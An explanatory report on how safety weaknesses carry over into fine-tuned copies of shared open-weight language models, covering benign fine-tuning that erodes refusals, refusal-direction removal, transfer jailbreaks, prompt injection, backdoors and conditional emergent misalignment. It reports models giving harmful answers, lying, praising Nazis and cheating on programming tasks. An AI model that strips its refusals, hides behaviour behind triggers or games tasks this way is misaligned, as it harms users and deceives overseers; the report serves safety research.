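# Security of fine-tuned copies of a shared AI model: which weaknesses, attacks and defences carry over

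## How one model becomes many copies

Most organisations cannot afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they start from a base model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it for their own work. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Each organisation's fine-tuned version is a copy, and two copies of the same base model are siblings. Siblings share nearly all of their training, including the part that taught the base model to refuse harmful requests. The security question is how much of the base model's weakness and protection each copy keeps.

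In a hypothetical case, a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the 8 billion adjustable numbers that determine its output. A hospital fine-tunes a copy to draft discharge summaries and answer patients' questions. A law firm fine-tunes another on contracts and memos. A software company fine-tunes a third on code and connects it to tools that let it read the company's repositories, run commands and open web pages. The three organisations share no data and may never learn that they built on the same model.

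### Making a copy

The developer first pretrains the model. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far). This produces a pretrained-only model, which continues any text it receives, harmful or not. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, using example answers and people's ratings of its output. The hospital downloads the model after this second stage.

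Fine-tuning on the hospital's documents can use the same arithmetic as pretraining. The difference is that it starts from the base model's finished weights instead of random ones. In full fine-tuning all 8 billion weights may change. The cheaper way is an adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the model while the originals stay fixed. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the tables of weights inside the model, LoRA replaces it with

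W' = W + BA

where training changes only B and A. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. Give B 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two add up, but B and A together hold only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. If the hospital attaches such pairs to four tables in each of 32 layers, the whole adapter comes to 16.8 million weights, roughly 0.2% of the model. At two bytes per weight that is a 34-megabyte file beside a 16-gigabyte one.

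A small file can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test suite for models whose weights someone has altered, counts LoRA among the cheap methods that have made safeguards easy to remove. It also describes how some developers keep their weights private and sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in examples, and the developer can screen them before training the copy, whereas nobody screens what the hospital does with weights on its own servers.

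Papers name these stages differently, which can mislead readers. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses "pretrained" for a released model that already refuses harmful requests, while *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) calls the same kind of model "base". Hossain and colleagues mostly use "base" for a model fresh from pretraining, with no safety training. In this report, the "base model" is the shared model that organisations fine-tune, which normally already refuses harmful requests, and the "pretrained-only model" is the earlier model it was built from.

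The wording can even change a result. Han and Takahashi compared Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, with eight of its relatives and reported an average safety loss of 4.9 percentage points. One of the eight is the pretrained-only Llama, which scores 17.5 points lower than the Instruct model but had no safety training to lose. The other seven, which are actual fine-tunes, lost about 3.1 points on average.

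### What happens to a copy afterwards

Copies are usually changed after their makers first save them. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 16-gigabyte model to about 4 gigabytes and lets it run on cheaper hardware. This rounding also changes the model's behaviour slightly, so a safety test on the full-precision version does not fully cover the compressed one.

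Distillation produces a more distant copy by training a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of an existing model. No weights are copied, but the new model can still pick up the original's behaviours because it is trained on those outputs.

Then the developer releases a successor version. It may be trained further from the old weights or from scratch, and outsiders often cannot tell which. The hospital has to decide whether to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model, and its old adapter will fit only if the new model's weight tables have the same shape. Hugging Face (2026), the company whose website hosts most published open models, reports that developers' engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately. Products are updated more slowly, so copies of superseded models probably stay in service long after developers lose interest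 in them.

### How concentrated the reuse is

By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face's site held more than 3 million public models. More than 170,000 of them were derived from Alibaba's Qwen model family, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's fall survey.

The figure depends on what one counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face put Qwen's total at 113,000, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. By August, its narrower count had reached 151,448, which was 2.6 times Meta's total, while Google had 82,506, according to the summer survey quoted by Constellation Research. The same month, Alibaba gave a figure of more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). None of these figures measures the number of copies like the hospital's. They include many models that are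 only quantised builds, and they leave out unpublished copies, though a hospital that fine-tunes on patient records is unlikely to publish the result.

Downloads are even more lopsided. In the summer survey, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models had never reached 200 downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. From January to July 2026, most open models from the United States with more than 100 billion parameters (weights) were Chinese models that Americans had fine-tuned, compressed, converted or fitted to particular chips. Some copies are themselves adapted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original.

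Many experiments on copies use open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, while the largest Chinese open release of early 2026 had 2.78 trillion. According to the same summer survey, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion account for 1%. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the small models' share. Even so, results on small models apply to a good part of what developers download, and less surely to the largest systems that companies run.

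Companies usually don't disclose what they do with such models. But on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of American firms that build on Chinese open-weight models. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, a story for the security news site The Record, Smalley (2026) names the three examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen concluded that firms choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

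IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told investigators it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so it is hard to tell from spending records which companies depend on which models.

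In the foreword to a House Homeland Security Committee investigation (2026), the chairmen warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", each of which carries the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and to require an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models a product contains. A model from California could spread in the same way. The chairmen's claim that each product carries the original's behaviour holds much better for some behaviours than for others.

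### Attacks, and what the attacker can reach

A jailbreak is a prompt, typed by the attacker, that gets a safety-trained model to produce something it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker may never prompt the model directly. The hostile instructions are in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a referral letter, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. The software company is most at risk from prompt injection because its copy both reads outside pages and runs commands. A model's attack surface is all the points at which someone can influence the model or what it does, and every new tool enlarges it.

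Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour ÷ all attempts

If a tester sends 200 jailbreak prompts to the hospital's copy and 30 draw harmful answers, the attack success rate is 15%. An attacker who can keep trying has a better chance than that. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

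Studies usually use another language model to judge which answers are harmful. Tan and colleagues have the judge score each answer 1 or 0, then take the average. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which grades answers from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are. When the team altered models' weights, increases in that score correlated loosely with increases on three other safety benchmarks, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. Two studies that used different judges can therefore report quite different numbers for similar behaviour.

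An attacker's access to the target matters as much as skill. An attacker with access to the weights (white-box) can inspect the model's internals, compute exactly which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, or retrain the model. The House chairmen estimated that removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An attacker who can only query the model (black-box) sends prompts, reads the replies and adjusts the prompts. Tan and colleagues add a no-box case, in which the attacker can neither access the weights nor query the model, and so gets no feedback before the attack.

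In the no-box setting, the hospital may keep its copy behind a login with no public interface, but anyone can download the base model it came from. An attacker who knows or guesses which base model that was has full access to a model closely related to the target and can prepare prompts on it. Tan and colleagues study this setting and measure the transfer success rate, the share of attack prompts that succeed both on the model used to make them and on another.

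### Refusal as a direction

While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. If each list has 4,096 numbers, it can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where prompts that the model handles similarly tend to lie near one another. Researchers can therefore look for refusal in the activations instead of waiting for the model's answer.

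The standard recipe is short. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer and average them. They do the same for harmless prompts, then subtract:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

With two dimensions instead of 4,096, averages of (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones would give the direction (2, 0), because the averages differ only along the first axis. Researchers can then shift the activations along that direction, which tends to make the model refuse more, or remove the component along it, which makes the model refuse less. Han and Takahashi cite work by Arditi and colleagues in which removing the direction from Qwen chat models raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to as much as about 80%.

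Describing refusal as a single direction in the model is a simplification. Han and Takahashi point to later studies that found several refusal directions, or that separated a model's representation of harm from its tendency to refuse. Others found that the direction drifts under fine-tuning. This drift is a problem for anyone responsible for copies, because a direction measured on the base model may fit the hospital's copy well or only roughly.

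A linear probe is a related tool for reading activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers calculate the refusal direction by subtracting two averages, but they fit a probe to labelled examples. The label can be anything, such as harmful or harmless, true or false, or, in Tan and colleagues' case, whether a jailbreak will carry over to other models. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to generate its output.

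### Four sources of weakness

A copy can be weak for four reasons, and the hospital's could suffer from all of them at once.

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak on the public base model, and it also works on the hospital's copy. The copy has inherited that weakness. The law firm's and the software company's copies probably have it too, and only the base model's developer could have fixed it for everyone.

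Next the tester asks for help forging a prescription, without using any trick. The base model refuses, but the hospital's copy complies. Fine-tuning introduced this weakness, possibly without any obvious mistake by the hospital, since it can make a model less likely to refuse even when every training example is harmless. The law firm's copy, which was trained on different documents, may still refuse.

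Other failures depend on the deployment context: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), users, subject matter, language, format and tools. The hospital's copy might refuse to write the forged prescription in an English chat but write it when the same request is laid out like a discharge form, because the form resembles the text it learned to complete. If the hospital tested only the chat window, it would miss this failure.

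Somebody may also have planted a weakness on purpose. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until it is activated by a trigger, such as a particular phrase, or by a later change to the model. An attacker could build one into the base model before publication, or add a few doctored records to the hospital's own training data. Ordinary testing will probably miss it because the testers do not know the trigger.

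These categories can overlap. If the backdoor was already in the base model, the hospital's copy inherited it, and if a document format triggers it, the failure also depends on context. Separating the categories is still useful because each requires a different comparison. Testers have to run the same prompts on the copy and its base model to tell whether a weakness was inherited or introduced by fine-tuning. They can find context-dependent failures by testing the same copy in different settings.

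Comparing a fine-tuned copy with its base model requires knowing what the base model was. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that model cards, the descriptions that publishers attach to their models, are shorter and more often based on templates in later generations. A hospital that starts from somebody else's copy of a copy may therefore struggle to identify the base model.

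## Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Even if the hospital knows which base model it started from, it can't assume that its copy still refuses what the base model refused. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews that result and later ones like it, including a Llama 2 chat model that became less safe after training on school maths problems. Newer models have the same problem, to very different degrees.

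### Which harmless data weakens refusal

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. It began to list steps after brief LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

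The team repeated this kind of comparison on 138 copies of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They counted a copy as weakened if the share of harmful requests it answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 of the 138 were weakened. For each of seven models, they trained three LoRA copies on each of five datasets, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

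| Training data | Content | Weakened copies | Typical rise in harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | general instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | general instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | coding instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | school maths problems | 3 of 21 | a few points at most |
| MedQA | medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | a few points at most |

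The three GSM8K exceptions were all copies of OLMo-2-13B, and rose by 23 to 35 points. With the instruction data, the effect also depended on the base model. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and its fine-tuned copies answered between 34% and 59%. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. Ministral-8B already answered 24.3% before fine-tuning, and one of its copies answered 91.7%.

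The MedQA row is only somewhat encouraging for the hospital. MedQA's exam questions have fixed answers, whereas discharge summaries and replies to patients are open-ended, so they are probably more like Dolly.

Fine-tuning on very little ordinary data can be enough to make a model less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, with five passes through the data. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Training on 100 Dolly examples did similar damage to both models. Each figure is an average over two seeds.

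This training was harsh, though. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most organisations would notice that and discard the copy. Qwen is more worrying because it lost under 5 points on MMLU while most of its refusals disappeared.

Training a LoRA adapter on the same 100 examples did no measurable harm. Llama ended at 2.4% and Qwen at 4.5%, both slightly below where they started. With 5,000 examples, Llama reached 44.8% but Qwen only 9.1%. So the harm seen with 100 examples applies to full fine-tuning, and an organisation that trains an adapter can use more examples before refusal weakens, though how many more depends on the model.

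Other LoRA results only partly fit this picture. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on GSM8K, although Cao and colleagues found the same model unharmed by that dataset. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained the model on a cleaned version of Alpaca and saw hardly any damage. Their judge scored its answers to AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, at 1.13 on a scale from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit help. The training recipes, tests and versions of the data differ between studies, and nobody has worked out which difference is responsible. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on Alpaca is therefore likely, but not certain, to weaken its refusals.

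### The audit of public copies

In all these experiments, researchers made the copies themselves. In November 2026, Han and Takahashi published a paper that audits copies other people had made and released, and presents a patch meant to restore the copies' safety.

Han and Takahashi started from a census of Hugging Face models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Four popular base models had about 2,700 derivatives between them, which a keyword filter cut to about 1,300. A language model then graded how well each publisher had documented its model's task, method, data and safety. Han and Takahashi read the best-documented model cards and picked a varied set by hand, keeping eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They deliberately included models that somebody had made unsafe, so the averages describe this panel and can't be used to estimate what share of public copies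 has lost its safety.

The audit scored each model from 0 to 100 on four axes, using 15 public benchmarks:

- Safety: resistance to harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection.
- Cyber: refusal to help with hacking.
- Excess: willingness to answer harmless requests that merely look dangerous.
- General: knowledge and reasoning.

Higher is better on every axis. A benchmark's safety score is 100 minus its attack success rate in percent. The table shows each model's change from its base model, in points.

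| Model | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (pretrained-only) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
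| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **Copies of Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

The Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points of safety, mostly because of two models. Without the pretrained-only model, the average loss falls to about 3.1 points, and without Aegis-SFT-DPO as well, it falls to 1.25. The median change across all eight models is a loss of about 2.5 points. A typical copy in this group lost a little safety, but one lost a lot and one gained.

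A fine-tuned model's safety score can rise because the model refuses more requests of every kind. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points for safety but lost 29.7 for excess, because it refused far more harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The four Qwen copies together gained 0.7 points for safety and lost 20.1 for excess. Anyone who tested them only on harmful requests would conclude that fine-tuning had done them no harm.

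The model in the Abliterated row lost only 1.9 points, which is odd because that name usually means somebody has removed the model's refusal direction. The base model scored only 55.8 for safety, so it had less to lose than one might expect, but the result also suggests that the score is a crude measure of refusal. Three judge models voted on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. The tests also used a system prompt that told every model to refuse unsafe requests, so copies that run without one may do worse.

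Han and Takahashi also tested a few larger models. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained an average of 1.4 points for safety but lost 8.4 for cyber, and four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 for safety. Publishers' model cards were a poor guide to these changes, since copies whose cards mentioned safety ranged from almost unchanged to much worse.

### Medical copies and their general-purpose counterparts

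Medical models are the nearest public equivalent of the hospital's copy. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one such model, II-Medical, with the Qwen3 models from which they were fine-tuned. The test uses 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, in which the user gradually moves towards a request that breaks medical ethics. Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10. At 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 scored 5.60 and II-Medical scored 4.50. At 32 billion, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85, so the larger model lost more.

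Two pairs from one developer can't show what medical training does in general. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 14 pairs. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. The study measured how often the model's responses broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

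Seven of the 14 medical models broke the principles less often than their counterparts. The average difference was 3.4 points in the medical models' favour, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). The developer's training method seems to matter more than the subject. UltraMedical and OpenBioLLM both include models built on Llama 3, yet the UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts and the OpenBioLLM models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Many of the medical models also had little room to be less safe than their counterparts, since the Llama models in the study broke the principles on 80.7% of instructions on average.

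Besides refusing less, a medically fine-tuned copy can become more likely to abandon correct judgments, a problem that refusal benchmarks could miss. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave models cases in which the patient contradicts the evidence, for example by denying any drinking when blood tests point to alcohol damage. Qwen3-8B abandoned 27.3% of the judgments it had got right without the contradiction, compared with 50.0% (14 of 28) for a medically fine-tuned copy.

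### Why refusal weakens

The evidence suggests that copies that lose their refusals still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues found that a linear probe fitted to each base model still separated the two in all of its copies, including those that answered most of the harmful requests. Refusal also returns after little retraining, whereas a model that had to learn from scratch what counts as harmful would surely need more. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had weakened safety, Guo and colleagues got the attack success rate back to 0% by training on ten safety examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, they needed 50.

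Another explanation is that refusal is shallow, meaning that it depends mostly on the first few words of the answer. A model that has begun with an apology will usually go on to refuse, and one that has begun with "Step 1" will usually go on to help. Answers in ordinary training data begin helping immediately, so each example makes a direct opening a little more likely. Suppose a base model, given a harmful request, has a 95% chance of opening with an apology and a 5% chance of opening with a direct answer. If it always picks the likelier opening, it will still apologise after fine-tuning raises the 5% to 45%, but will answer directly once the figure reaches 55%.

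Guo and colleagues tested this by forcing damaged copies to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. They used two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had received extra refusal training before being fine-tuned on the 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other, where about a third of the requests still got a harmful answer after the refusal phrase. The opening words therefore have a large effect, but they don't account for all of the lost safety.

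Other researchers look at the weights. If learning a task and learning to be harmful change some of the same weights in the same way, then training on one will bring a bit of the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained a model on harmful answers and recorded how its weights changed. Call that change V. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured at each step t how far the weights θ had moved in the same direction:

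movement towards harm = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

Suppose a model has only two weights and V is (3, 4), which has length 5. If harmless training changes the weights by (1, 2), the movement towards harm is (1×3 + 2×4) / 5 = 2.2. In the real run, this movement rose steadily to about 6 while the model's safety score fell from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped sharply to below 1. This delay would be expected if the model stops refusing only once the odds have shifted far enough.

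The overlap is real, but it may not be specific to harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues produced V by training on example answers, which is also how they fine-tuned on Dolly, so some of the shared movement could come from learning to answer in a certain style. A control in *Safety Offset Learning* also suggests this. The weight changes from training on 100 ordinary examples had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with those from one harmful dataset and 0.11 with those from another (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). Yet in a matched experiment, training on ordinary examples did not change the model's harmfulness score.

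The choice of fine-tuning examples affects how much safety is lost, but even harmless examples chosen to conflict least with safety do plenty of damage. If overlap were the main cause, choosing such examples should prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues tested two published selection methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate was 52.7% with the first method and 66.7% with the second, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. For the copy with the most extra refusal training, the second method's selection did worse than a random one.

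Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns detection into refusal. They locate this disruption in the last layers. After fine-tuning, the likelihood of a refusal was 11.2 times as sensitive as before to small weight changes in one part of the final layer, while the likelihood of answers to science questions was 1.2 times as sensitive. They also copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the answer begins, and this recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusing.

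That last number is weak evidence of where the break occurred. The final layer's activations feed directly into the choice of the first word, so copying them should carry over nearly the whole difference in any case. Cao and colleagues found signs of an earlier break. At the last token before the answer, the fine-tuned models represented harmful requests more like harmless ones, and in five of the eight models this was visible by the middle layers. Copies that kept less separation between the two kinds of request tended to show a larger rise in compliance with harmful ones (rank correlation −0.87).

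Broken routing is the best supported of these explanations, at least for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. But it isn't really a rival to shallow refusal, since both predict a failure just as the answer begins, and no experiment has yet distinguished them. It also doesn't give the hospital a quick test of the model's internals. In the public audit, Sushi-Coder's refusal direction was almost identical to its base model's, but its safety score still fell by 13.5 points.

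### How much a safety score moves by chance

Most studies train one copy and test it once. Fraser and colleagues checked how much such results depend on chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each copy 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

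In the worst case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests between copies with the same data and settings. Part of this difference came from the random choice of words when the models answered. Repeated tests of a single copy also gave different scores, which varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, made the Llama copies more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral copies. More passes through the data either raised the harmfulness score or left it high, whereas Qi and colleagues saw a small fall between one pass and five.

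The paper describes its two starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained-only versions. Some of the rise in harmfulness may therefore come from the models learning to follow instructions, rather than from losing refusals. The variation between seeds is informative whichever versions were used, and so is a further check. Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the training questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage, so the cause seems to be the new content or style of the answers rather than running LoRA on a compressed model.

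Cao and colleagues started from models that refuse harmful requests. They found that the share of harmful requests answered typically varied by 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26, between copies that differed only in random seed. In 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, whether a copy counted as weakened depended only on the seed.

A model's safety score can also change without any change to its weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching on Qwen3-1.7B's option to reason before answering raised its rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the increase was only 1.7 points.

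In the public audit, the safety scores of six of the seven fine-tuned Llama copies changed by less than 7 points, and each copy came from a single training run. If public copies vary with the random seed as much as Cao and colleagues' copies did, some of those small losses could have been gains had the makers trained again on the same data with a different seed.

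## Failures that appear only in certain contexts

Repeating a safety test shows how much its score varies by chance, but it can't reveal a failure that appears only in a setting the test never includes, such as the hospital's discharge form. In several of the experiments below, copies gave dangerous answers to harmless questions because the prompt resembled part of their training data.

### Defining the weakness

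A copy has a context-dependent weakness if fine-tuning has made it fail much more often in some deployment contexts than in ordinary use, given the same underlying requests. Measuring this takes four failure rates, two from the copy and two from its base model:

effect of context = (copy in context − copy in ordinary use) − (base model in context − base model in ordinary use)

Suppose the base model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in a chat window and 3% of requests on a discharge form. For the hospital's fine-tuned copy, the rates are 4% and 30%. Fine-tuning has widened the gap between the two contexts by (30 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 25 percentage points. If the base model had already given harmful answers to 29% of requests on the form, the copy would have inherited the problem from it.

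A general loss of refusal differs from a context-specific failure because it raises the failure rate in the chat window too. A gap in specialist knowledge also shows up in both places. A copy that never learned that two drugs interact will give bad advice however the doctor words the question. If the copy answers correctly in chat but wrongly on the form, missing knowledge isn't the problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. When a user asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, the model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

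A planted backdoor can produce the same four rates as an accidental weakness, so testers can't tell from the model's answers alone which of the two they have found.

Some cases are harder to classify. If a system prompt tells a copy to be malicious and the copy obeys, the base model may obey as well, so the copy's failures count only to the extent that they exceed the base model's. A copy trained on bad medical advice that gives more of it is doing what it learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) excludes that case from emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the training data. It is still a context-dependent weakness if the copy behaves well on other subjects. A failure can also be common in one context and occasional elsewhere, in which case the copy has both a general weakness and a context-dependent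 one.

### Emergent misalignment behind a cue

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning clearly at odds with human values, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove this behaviour or only hide it. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025 without publishing their sizes. The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and the team sampled 100 answers to each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. Answers that scored below 30 counted as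 misaligned, and the team discarded incoherent ones.

One remedy is to dilute the harmful data with harmless data. The team generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and harmless recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They then fine-tuned on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes. Each test question had an ordinary version and a nautical one. With the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of those questions. The judges removed answers that were themselves recipes, so these figures measure misalignment that had spread beyond cooking.

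The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions with any of the mixtures. But its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some with a 10% mixture and more with a 30% mixture, so GPT-4.1's weakness was not entirely limited to particular contexts.

The effect was much larger when the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The cue was a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a Python string, as if filling in a code template. The eight questions were the same as before.

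| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the fine-tuning data barely changed the rate of misaligned answers with the cue. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the cue, so fine-tuning accounts for practically all of the 22.3%.

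A cue can also be something any customer might type. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, on a mixture of bad security advice and harmless chat. The fine-tuned model behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the user asked for an explanation suitable for a complete beginner.

Another remedy is to train on harmless data afterwards. The team took GPT-4o copies already fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat. After all 10,000, the rate of misaligned answers with the cue was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. With three copies and 800 answers from each, that is about ten misaligned answers with the cue and one without. The extra training removed most of the harm even with the cue present, but a small context-dependent weakness remained. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1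 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of harmless examples.

Later training may remove less misalignment from copies that use tools. In an Anthropic experiment described by Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents. The software company's copy, which runs commands and reads web pages, is closer to those agents than to a chatbot.

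### Inoculation prompting

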